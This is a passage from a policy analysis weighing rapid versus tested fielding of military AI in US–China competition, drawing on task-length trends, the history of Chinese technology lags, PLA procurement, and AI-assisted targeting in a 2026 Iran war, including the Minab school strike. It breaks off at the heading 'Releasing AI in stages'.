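METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In METR's original data, which METR (2026) revisited in January, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

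At that pace, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. If a force takes a year to put a model into service, the newest model by then will handle tasks ten times as long. These are largely software tasks, however, and a tenfold gain in the length of programming tasks a model can handle will not let it find ten times as many tanks. Once a model is good enough for a military job, a better one may add little. Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026) of *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, says that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have so far kept them from wide deployment.

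### From a model gap to a fielded lead

Integration time is the number of months between a model's release and its effective use by troops. The lead that matters in a war is then

fielded lead = model gap + rival's integration time − own integration time

Suppose China matches an American model three months after its release, the Chinese military needs 12 months to integrate its version, and the US military needs 6. American troops would use their model well from month 6 and Chinese troops theirs from month 15, so the lead would be nine months. Three more months of American testing would cut the lead to six months.

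| Case | Model gap | Rival's integration time | Own integration time | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 12 | 6 | 9 months |
| Three more months of testing | 3 | 12 | 9 | 6 months |
| A faster rival | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 month |
| A faster rival and more testing | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 months behind |

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army's Cyber Institute, argues for fielding AI quickly in an article for the Modern War Institute. He says ideas in AI spread within months or even weeks through publications, open models and the movement of researchers. By contrast, only nine countries have built nuclear weapons, even though the physics has long been public, because the materials are hard to get. He reasons that if nobody can keep an AI breakthrough to themselves, the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power and skilled people to use it, and fields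 it fastest. He warns that the capability spreads to adversaries during every week a model spends in testing or integration.

The formula largely supports him. When the model gap is only a few months, the two integration times determine who is ahead, so a country with better models can still fall behind. But skipping tests can delay effective use. Suppose the US military skips three months of testing and issues the model at month 3, but the model makes so many errors that operators switch it off for five months. Effective use then starts at month 8, and the lead is seven months instead of nine.

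Much of the delay that Dotterrer describes comes from hardware and staffing, not testing. Ships, aircraft and forward bases need hardware that can run a model without a connection to a data centre. The army trains officers in AI but promotes them less often than their peers, so many have reason to leave. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models cannot solve either problem, and waiving tests would not help.

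### Would early exclusive access help?

Elbaum would instead widen the initial gap. He proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff in AI companies to learn what their next models will be able to do. When a model has an important new capability, the company would give the military exclusive access for a time before releasing the model to the public. During that time, the Pentagon would adapt it to military work using fresh operational data and automated safety checks.

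Delaying a model's public release would extend the lead over China only to the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Suppose the lead is normally nine months, and a company finishes a model in month 0 but releases it in month 3. If Chinese developers need the model's outputs to match it, they fall three months further behind, and the lead becomes twelve months. If they would have matched it in nine months by their own work, the lead is still nine months. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

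The Pentagon could also use the exclusive months for testing. If most Chinese progress comes from distillation, the Pentagon could test for three more months and keep its nine-month lead. Extra testing time is a better argument for the proposal than speed alone, but the company would lose three months of sales, and another American company could end the exclusivity by releasing a similar model. Liaison staff would cost less because they could help engineers prepare networks and tests before a model's release without delaying it.

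### How much risk is a short lead worth?

A delay uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. Three months of testing takes a third of a nine-month lead but all of a three-month lead. However, a short lead also justifies less risk, because the advantage it gives is brief.

Suppose war has a 4 per cent chance of starting in any year, or about 1 per cent in any three months. Skipping three months of tests to gain three months of lead then brings a 1 per cent chance that a war will start during that extra time. Suppose also that the tests had a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious fault. If the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for two years, the chance that a war starts while it is present is 20 per cent of 8 per cent, or 1.6 per cent. If users would find and fix it within six months, the chance is 0.4 per cent. If the fault would do about as much harm in a war as the extra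 lead would do good, skipping the tests is worthwhile only if users fix the fault within six months, not if it lasts two years.

Doubling the yearly chance of war doubles all these figures, so a more dangerous rivalry does not by itself favour skipping the tests. An expectation of war within weeks would favour skipping them, because the fault would have less time to matter than the example assumes. A very long lead would too. If skipping the tests secured a ten-year lead that would otherwise be lost, the chance of a war during that lead would be about one in three, and a 1.6 per cent risk would be small by comparison.

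The connections to sensors and weapons are harder to replace than the model, so faults in them are likely to last longer. It therefore makes sense to test the connections thoroughly and to prepare quick, repeatable tests for each new model.

### Chips, networks and people

Computing power becomes obsolete more slowly than models do. According to Dotterrer, 18 of the 20 largest clusters of AI chips in December 2025 mainly used chips that were no longer Nvidia's newest generation. He counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, a crude measure because data centres vary greatly in size. He also says that the big American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and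 $12.4 billion in China, though this leaves out money from the Chinese state.

The chip lead still depends on policy and enforcement. The White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, then announced tighter restrictions in November 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. China also has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity much faster, which will matter more as data centres grow. Epoch AI explains that a company with less computing power finds it harder to run experiments, train large models and serve many users, but can make up part of the difference by using its chips more efficiently.

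Military networks and trained people take years to build, as the United States found with precision strike, and a rival cannot acquire them by downloading software. The people who adapt a general model to a particular military problem learn much of what they know on the job. This kind of lead can still shrink. The American share of leading AI researchers fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 per cent. A force that built good networks and kept its specialists could quickly use each new model, whichever company made it.

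### Could a small lead start to grow?

AI might help researchers build better AI, which would speed up their research further. A short lead could then give a much larger advantage, even if it got no longer. Suppose China reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the United States. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, American models can handle tasks about 1.35 times as long as Chinese models can. At the pace METR currently measures, the ratio is 1.8, and if the length doubled every month, it would be 8.

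For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader would need something its rival could not soon get, such as more chips for experiments or a powerful model that it kept to itself. Otherwise the rival would speed up too. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list the help that American models give to Chinese researchers as one of the American sources of Chinese progress.

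Nobody knows whether such a loop is close to sustaining itself. In the interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed OpenAI's figures showing that its researchers' spending on its coding tool was doubling every month. He thought the researchers were probably getting a lot of value from the tool, but did not consider this strong evidence that AI progress would run away within six months. He still thought the possibility was serious enough to track closely.

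A growing lead, if there were one, would come from developing AI rather than fielding it. AI companies use their models to write code and help design experiments for the next model. The pace of that work would change little whether the Pentagon switched off GenAI.mil for a year or gave every soldier an AI agent. The companies earn some money from military contracts, and their engineers learn a little from military users, but neither requires the Pentagon to skip tests.

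## How fast has China followed in military technology?

How long an American lead in military AI lasts depends partly on how quickly China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can put a new technology to use. Since the 1960s, the PLA has adopted a series of technologies after foreign militaries did, sometimes decades later and sometimes within months.

The nuclear dates in the table are for first tests, because China has not published when its first bombs were ready for use. The other dates are for entry into service, or the earliest good public evidence of it.

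| Technology | First abroad | China | Lag | Limits of the Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | 1964 | 19 years | No missile to carry it until 1966 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | 1967 | Under 15 years | No missile that could reach the US mainland until about 1981 |
| Precision ballistic missile | United States (Pershing II), 1983 | DF-21C, mid-2000s | Over 20 years | Similar role, but the Americans had scrapped theirs under a treaty |
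| Armed drone | United States (Predator), 2001 | GJ-1, by 2014 | Up to 13 years | China has not used it in a war |
| Stealth fighter | United States (F-22), 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years | Weaker engines, easier to detect |
| Carrier with electromagnetic catapults | United States (*Gerald R. Ford*), 2017 | *Fujian*, 2025 | 8 years | No nuclear power |
| Hypersonic glider | Russia (Avangard), December 2019 | DF-17, by 2020 | A year at most | Much shorter range |

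A hypersonic glider rides a rocket to more than five times the speed of sound, then glides and manoeuvres towards its target. China may have fielded one first, since it paraded the DF-17 almost three months before Russia declared Avangard in service. The US Army planned to field a glider by 2023 but missed that date.

The lags get shorter towards the bottom of the table, but this exaggerates China's progress because the table includes only technologies that China has fielded. The United States put a nuclear-powered carrier into service in 1961 and a stealth bomber in the 1990s, and China still has neither. The lags also depend on the starting point. The US Navy had steam catapults by 1954, and counting from then would make the catapult lag about seventy years, although China skipped steam, as a follower sometimes can.

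A follower can also move fast once it has the basic skills. China went from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while the United States took more than seven years and France eight.

### Buying, copying and stealing

MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) calls the PLA's strategy "absorptive" because the PLA spends most of its technical effort on using inventions from elsewhere. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until about 1960, then withdrew its advisers and left China to finish the bomb alone. China later bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine and put it into service in 2012. It also bought a licence to build Russia's Su-27 fighter, broke the agreement in 2004 and made its own version, the J-11.

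Engineers copied other weapons by taking apart foreign examples. The J-15 carrier fighter was based on a Soviet design that China had also bought from Ukraine. It could take off from a ski-jump carrier with only half its fuel or with four missiles, and Chinese media called it a "flopping fish".

China used espionage to obtain designs that nobody would sell it. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including blueprints of American stealth fighters.

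China now depends less on foreign weapons. The latest Pentagon assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, finds that Chinese arms imports fell by two-thirds in five years, though China still buys some helicopter and aircraft engines abroad. The PLA also draws on civilian companies and universities under military-civil fusion, a policy that Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015.

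### Why copying became harder

Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that all this access had helped China much less than most people assumed. Copying saves time and money only if the follower can easily develop the skills to use a foreign design and the know-how behind it spreads easily. Germany met both conditions when it copied *Dreadnought* in a few years. Since then, weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million.

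Complexity raises the first barrier because the skills are now so specialised. Car makers could switch to making aircraft engines during the First World War, but a modern car factory cannot make a stealth fighter. Complexity raises the second barrier because much of the know-how is tacit. Engineers learn it through years of prototypes and tests and cannot fully write it down. Even the Americans have lost some of theirs, and needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for nuclear warheads because few records survived and nearly all the experts had left.

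Jet engines are the best evidence for the argument. China spent about $22 billion developing engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 stealth fighter still entered service with an older, weaker engine, because the one intended for it had serious problems, including an explosion in a ground test. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, not much better than the German Me 262's engines in 1944, while the Russian Su-27's engines needed one every 400 hours.

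Stealth was also hard to copy. On the F-117, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the aircraft visible to radar. China had both stolen designs and the wreck of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, yet Gilli and Gilli found features on the J-20's sides, rear and small forward wings that made it easier to detect than the F-22.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet", by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, concludes that China saved little time or money by developing its J-20 fighter after the American F-22. Each aircraft took about twenty years to develop. The paper cites estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. It puts the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though these prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

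Anonymous Chinese sources admitted that the PLA had rushed the J-20 into service because of tension in the South China Sea. The 12-year lag in the table is therefore the time China took to field an immature stealth fighter. When Gilli and Gilli wrote, the F-22 had been in service for 14 years and China still had no fighter to match it.

The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) took the argument to mean that the first mover's advantage in military technology may be growing. But according to that argument, the advantage comes from tacit knowledge built up through long testing and refinement, so a state that fields a system early gains it only if it keeps testing and refining the system.

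### What China has fielded since 2019

Gilli and Gilli challenged the theory early on, criticising Horowitz, among others, for treating military hardware as easy to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, and in *Correspondence* (2019) they and colleagues debated how far rising powers can imitate. China's later record provides a better test than either side had then.

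The J-20 has improved, and China now has more than 200 of them, which exceeds the American F-22 fleet. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, so China had a fixed number to exceed. But the United States and its allies have more than a thousand F-35s. In September 2025, China showed its carrier *Fujian* launching a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from electromagnetic catapults. The American carrier *Gerald R. Ford* also has electromagnetic catapults but had not yet launched an F-35 from them.

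Engines have improved more slowly. According to the Department of Defense, China increasingly makes its own, but further progress is likely to be gradual. The department also reports that two Chinese companies flew prototypes of a still newer generation of combat aircraft in December 2024, and it expects such aircraft to be in service by 2035.

The best combat test of a recent Chinese fighter came in May 2025, when, according to American officials, Pakistani pilots flying the J-10C shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales. The J-10C is not a stealth aircraft, and one clash is little evidence of how it would perform in a long war, but the clash shows that a Chinese fighter can work well against a capable opponent.

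On this evidence, complexity can delay a determined follower by ten or twenty years without stopping it. This fits the theory, since Gilli and Gilli denied that China was bound to fail. Money may shorten the delay. China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to a Washington consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

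A stronger objection is that China can often counter a weapon instead of copying it. The Department of Defense lists the DF-26, with a range of up to 4,000 kilometres, among China's fielded missiles that can attack ships. Gilli and Gilli reply that countermeasures only cancel an enemy's advantage, and that a state wanting air power far from home must still build carriers. They are right about distant wars, but in a war over Taiwan, China might achieve its aim just by keeping American ships away.

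### Which pattern does AI fit?

An AI model spreads more easily than a jet engine, because a thief with the drawings of a turbine blade still has to learn how to make it, whereas a copied model file needs only suitable computers to run. Civilian skills also transfer, since a programmer who can adapt a chatbot for a bank can adapt one for a military headquarters. The PLA also benefits directly from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) found from more than 80 papers and patents that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

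The chips are more like jet engines, because making them requires extreme precision and years of factory experience. China has worked around this with familiar methods. According to the Department of Defense, Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million AI chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips. China is also investing in its own chip factories. These methods have kept its AI companies working, but a shortage of advanced chips still limited them in 2024.

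Command systems are likely to be the hardest part to copy, because each military connects them differently to its sensors, weapons and procedures. Gilli and Gilli expected militaries to need heavy investment and a lot of trial and error to use AI in weapon systems, and they note that software already causes most of the delays in advanced weapons.

But China can build a simpler system than the American one for its own forces, and it can begin with a few tasks, such as finding ships in satellite images. The lag for a complete network could therefore be long even if useful parts arrive quickly. The stealth fighter's 12-year lag is a poor guide to how long either will take, because a military can improve software in service far more easily than an airframe.

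### Tenders, demonstrations and use

Chinese records show that the PLA wants such systems. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests and found one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to match intelligence from many sources by the target's location. Many requests allowed only three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, and could not tell whether the products worked or the PLA adopted them.

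Contract awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. There were a fifth more awards in May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The 2,090 awards with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. These are small sums for a military with a budget in the hundreds of billions, though the study could not include secret contracts.

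The same records show how much the PLA relies on civilian industry. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests still favoured older companies by requiring bidders to have operated for at least three years, although the PLA also asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

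China has also shown a good deal of hardware. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Beijing's September 2025 parade focused on unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and pilotless combat aircraft. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products in them had been built.

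Some of the claims are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that a normal planning team would need 48 hours. That would give the team about 17 seconds for each scenario, so the comparison can hardly describe real staff work.

There is much less evidence that China is using military AI. The Department of Defense found that AI features advertised at China's 2024 Zhuhai airshow were either hopes or modest functions for narrow tasks. Unmanned systems promoted as using AI generally still needed people to pilot them remotely, program fixed targets in advance or give them extensive instructions. The clearest operational example is hacking, where groups linked to the Chinese state have used AI to scout networks and refine their commands. The PLA also increasingly uses AI and unmanned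 systems in exercises.

The Pentagon's assessment mostly describes 2024, so the PLA may have put much more into service since then. China also keeps its deployments secret, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that a system is not in use. The records suggest that China is experimenting widely and quickly, but they do not show how far its troops rely on AI.

### What the PLA cannot buy

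The PLA has never fought a war with its present weapons and organisation, and its services have little practice fighting together. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA issued a trial outline for joint operations in November 2020, its first new generation of doctrine since 1999. The outline was the first to explain how the regional commands, which would run a war, should direct joint operations. PLA leaders complain that they cannot update doctrine continuously as they learn.

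China's armed forces are trying to make up for this in training. Special units play the enemy by imitating American equipment, organisation and tactics, and officers on at least one course must complete three exercises as a regional commander. Such training can improve how a force works together, though the special units can only copy what China knows about the Americans.

By January 2024, China had long-range missiles and more than 359 surveillance satellites, over three times as many satellites as in 2018. But Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) judge in *Peace Disease* that the PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means finding and striking targets not chosen in advance. They drew partly on interviews with people from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. If their judgement is right, the PLA has acquired many parts of a precision-strike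 network faster than it has learned to use them together.

Submarine warfare is the clearest example of China following slowly. Jones and colleagues call it an "Achilles' heel" because the Chinese navy has been slow to develop modern ways of detecting submarines, though it is working on them. In 2024, American officials said a new Chinese nuclear-powered submarine had sunk at a shipyard, and Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists a "pier side sinking" among the Pentagon's disclosures.

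Corruption may make some fielded equipment less useful than it appears. Jones and colleagues describe defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. Xi has removed many senior officers, partly for corruption, and the researchers question whether he is choosing their replacements for loyalty over skill. The purge has not stopped the build-up, according to US military testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026).

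The PLA hopes AI can help with some of these weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues think it wants decision-support software partly because its leaders do not trust their officers' judgement. But officers who lack judgement may also be bad at noticing when the software is wrong. The command structure could also slow decisions, because PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar. If the two disagree about whether to attack a target, software that proposes it in seconds saves little time.

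## Would fielding lightly tested AI give the United States an advantage over China?

Unlike China, the United States has used its military AI in a war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude inside the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven also helped choose the weapons.

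The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but did not end the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

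The war is also a poor test of fielding immature technology, because soldiers had practised with Maven for years. Claude was added more recently, but the published figures do not separate its contribution from that of the rest of the system.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review.

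Those officials blamed bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. Staff later loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is not clear why.

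The pace of the attack left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Both accounts attribute the mistake to old data, but they differ on whether Maven made it harder to catch. That seems likely if Maven's users thought the system was checking the records for them.

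The Pentagon has not publicly settled the question. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried reports that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. Bloomberg's sources said the full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, when EconoTimes published *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September, a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

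Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and have reportedly caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures. These changes came from fielding the system, but an exercise could have revealed the same problem, because Iran did nothing to cause the error. Testers could have put a few outdated records into a practice target list and checked whether anyone noticed.

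Checking the targets need not have slowed the attack much either. If comparing satellite images took half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so analysts could have checked every target already on the list before it began.

### Why Iran is a poor guide to China

Planners had listed the Minab site years in advance, and many of the other first-day targets were presumably fixed sites too. In a war over Taiwan, many of the most important targets would be ships and mobile missile launchers. China also has far more means than Iran had to jam the links that carry data to Maven, attack the satellites that collect it, or put out decoys.

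Faster targeting also stops helping once a force can list targets faster than it can hit them. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day. According to a book on Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite, the system has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, about 15 times as many. Against China, the United States would probably run short of long-range missiles well before it ran short of targets.

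The war showed that American staffs can run this software for weeks in a large campaign. The PLA has no comparable experience, which gives the United States an advantage.

### What the January strategy has produced

Hegseth's seven Pace-Setting Projects have shown less progress. He set July 2026 as the deadline for their first demonstrations, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed it and has said nothing about the projects' status. Missing a six-month deadline suggests that permission to waive rules was not enough to make the projects fast, though it doesn't prove that they are failing.

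In October GAO published an audit of how the department oversees AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making its systems safe and trustworthy, which officials created partly to speed up adoption. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these results:

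- Four had not identified the system's operational risks.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

The sample is small, and GAO warned against generalising from it to the 378 AI uses that the department had counted by February. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so the answers don't reflect the strategy's effects. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill more during a reorganisation. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

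The Pentagon's independent testing office, which covers weapons of all kinds, has shrunk too. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though it had 45 by September. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. Its staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which would matter greatly against China. GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

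### What decides whether early fielding pays

Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind American ones. Suppose both militaries take equally long to put a model into service, so a new American system has a six-month lead, and proper testing would take three of those months. Suppose also that the untested version would work 60 per cent as well as the tested one, that repairing it would delay the tested version by a month, and that China would catch up a month sooner because it had seen the system in use.

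If the United States waits, it gets three months of full advantage. If it fields the system now, it gets four months at 60 per cent effectiveness and one at full effectiveness, equivalent to 3.4 months of full advantage. Fielding now therefore gains it 0.4 of a month, or about 12 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Effectiveness of early version | Repair delay | Months China gains | Gain from fielding now |
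|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 1 month | 1 | +0.4 months |
| Early version works better | 80% | 1 month | 1 | +1.2 months |
| Operators switch it off | 0% | 1 month | 1 | −2.0 months |
| Repairs take longer | 60% | 2 months | 1 | 0 |
| China learns nothing from it | 60% | 1 month | 0 | +1.4 months |
| China learns more from it | 60% | 1 month | 2 | −0.6 months |

Whether fielding now is the better choice depends most on the early version's effectiveness and China's reaction. With the other assumptions unchanged, it is better only if the early version is more than 50 per cent effective. The length of the lead matters less, since fielding now is still slightly better with a lead of either four or eight months.

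These gains are small compared with the period in which a war might start. If war with China is equally likely to begin in any month of the next ten years, a six-month head start covers 6 of those 120 months, or 5 per cent of the risk. A 0.4-month gain covers a third of 1 per cent.

A crisis over Taiwan in the near future would change this. If half of the ten-year risk fell evenly over the coming year, the six-month head start would cover 25 per cent of the ten-year risk. If war could come only in the next six months, the head start would cover all of the risk. Even then, the better choice would depend on the month war began. In the starting example, fielding now is better if war comes in the first three months, because the tested version would not be ready. Waiting is better if war comes in the fourth or sixth month, and the choice makes no difference in the fifth.

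Hegseth could object that the United States can gain a new head start with every model, and that a six-month lead renewed every six months would keep it ahead for the whole decade. That would require a force that can test, connect and update one model after another, and skipping the tests for any one model does little to build such a force.

### Four uses of AI

The answer also depends on what the AI does.

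| Use | Cost of failure | Ease of withdrawal | Speed of learning | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Usually low | Easy | Fast | Field now |
| Intelligence analysis | Low until someone acts on an error | Easy | Fast if analysts check the sources | Field now, but check before acting |
| Targeting support | High | Hard once staff depend on it | Fast in exercises, slow in war | Test first, then expand |
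| Autonomous weapons | High, with faults shared by many copies | Hard after launch | Slow in peacetime | Test fully, with narrow exceptions |

**Office software.** Emil Michael, the under secretary, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). The department had to write about 1,400 such reports in 2020. Saving that much time on each would free about 150 full-time staff in a department of three million. The time saved would be worthwhile, and users can easily go back to writing reports themselves. But it would hardly affect the military balance, and the PLA can use Chinese models for its own paperwork.

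**Intelligence analysis.** The same kind of chatbot can do much more harm here. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an incident during the war with Iran, when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

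The chatbot's mistake became dangerous because the report looked like any other. Analysts can gain much from AI that searches and summarises, and they can stop using it at any time. A sensible rule would require AI conclusions to be labelled and a person to check the original sources before anyone acts on them. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output across the military and intelligence agencies. An American lead in analysis would be worth little if mistaken AI output drew the United States into a clash with China.

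**Targeting support.** The possible advantage over China is larger here, because the PLA still seems to struggle with targets that it has not chosen in advance. But this also means the United States is probably ahead already and has time to test changes to a system that works. An AI system becomes harder to withdraw as the staff who could do the job by hand leave. Learning from combat is also slow if nobody records when AI was involved, because nobody can then compare the error rates of strikes with and without it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said in March that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

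A force often wants autonomous weapons because the enemy may jam the radio link, but jamming also prevents an operator from calling the weapon back. A thousand drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, which a thousand pilots would be unlikely to do. Ukraine uses its drones every day and can therefore correct them quickly, which the United States cannot do while it is at peace.

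If an invasion of Taiwan looks imminent, it would be reasonable to make an exception for some lightly tested weapons. A drone that attacks only large warships, in waters already cleared of civilian ships, will mostly fail by missing. But a few more weeks of advantage would not justify fielding a lightly tested drone that has to tell a military truck from a civilian one on a crowded road, because its mistakes could kill civilians.

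### The case for speed

In the debate that the Belfer Center summarised, the students defending the US strategy argued that technological inferiority is the greatest danger and that being first is the best deterrent. If Chinese leaders believed that American forces could find and sink an invasion fleet, they might never launch one, and preventing a war between the two countries would justify accepting many software errors.

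However, Chinese leaders have to believe that the system works, and successful tests are a good way to persuade them. The Assault Breaker trials impressed Soviet analysts before the United States had fielded anything. Chinese officers can also read about the American failures at Minab and over the Chinese ship.

Captain Dotterrer argues in his Modern War Institute article that adoption is the bottleneck, and his argument does not depend on deterrence. He notes that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within about 12 months, and he thinks China has designed its institutions to put them to use quickly.

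He is probably right about the bottleneck, but it comes more from hardware and staffing than from testing. Wider adoption also requires more evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry point out that in May the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

### The case for testing

Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will avoid a model if nobody has identified its faults. The accounts of Minab point to the opposite problem, since some users apparently trusted Maven too much. Testing helps with both problems. Users who had seen Maven accept an outdated record during a trial would not have expected it to catch such errors in a war.

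Scale is another reason to test. If 1 per cent of target records are out of date, a list of 1,000 contains ten mistakes, and 13,000 strikes would include 130. People working from the same records would make the same mistakes more slowly. That would not necessarily kill fewer civilians, but it would leave more time to notice an early mistake before repeating it. The software could be an improvement if engineers built checks in from the start.

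China would also look for errors and exploit them. Trials with jammers and decoys reveal more about how it would do so than peacetime use or a war against Iran, although advocates of speed can reply that no test range will reveal this fully. These trials need electronic-warfare specialists, whom the Pentagon's testing office lacks.

### Releasing AI in stages

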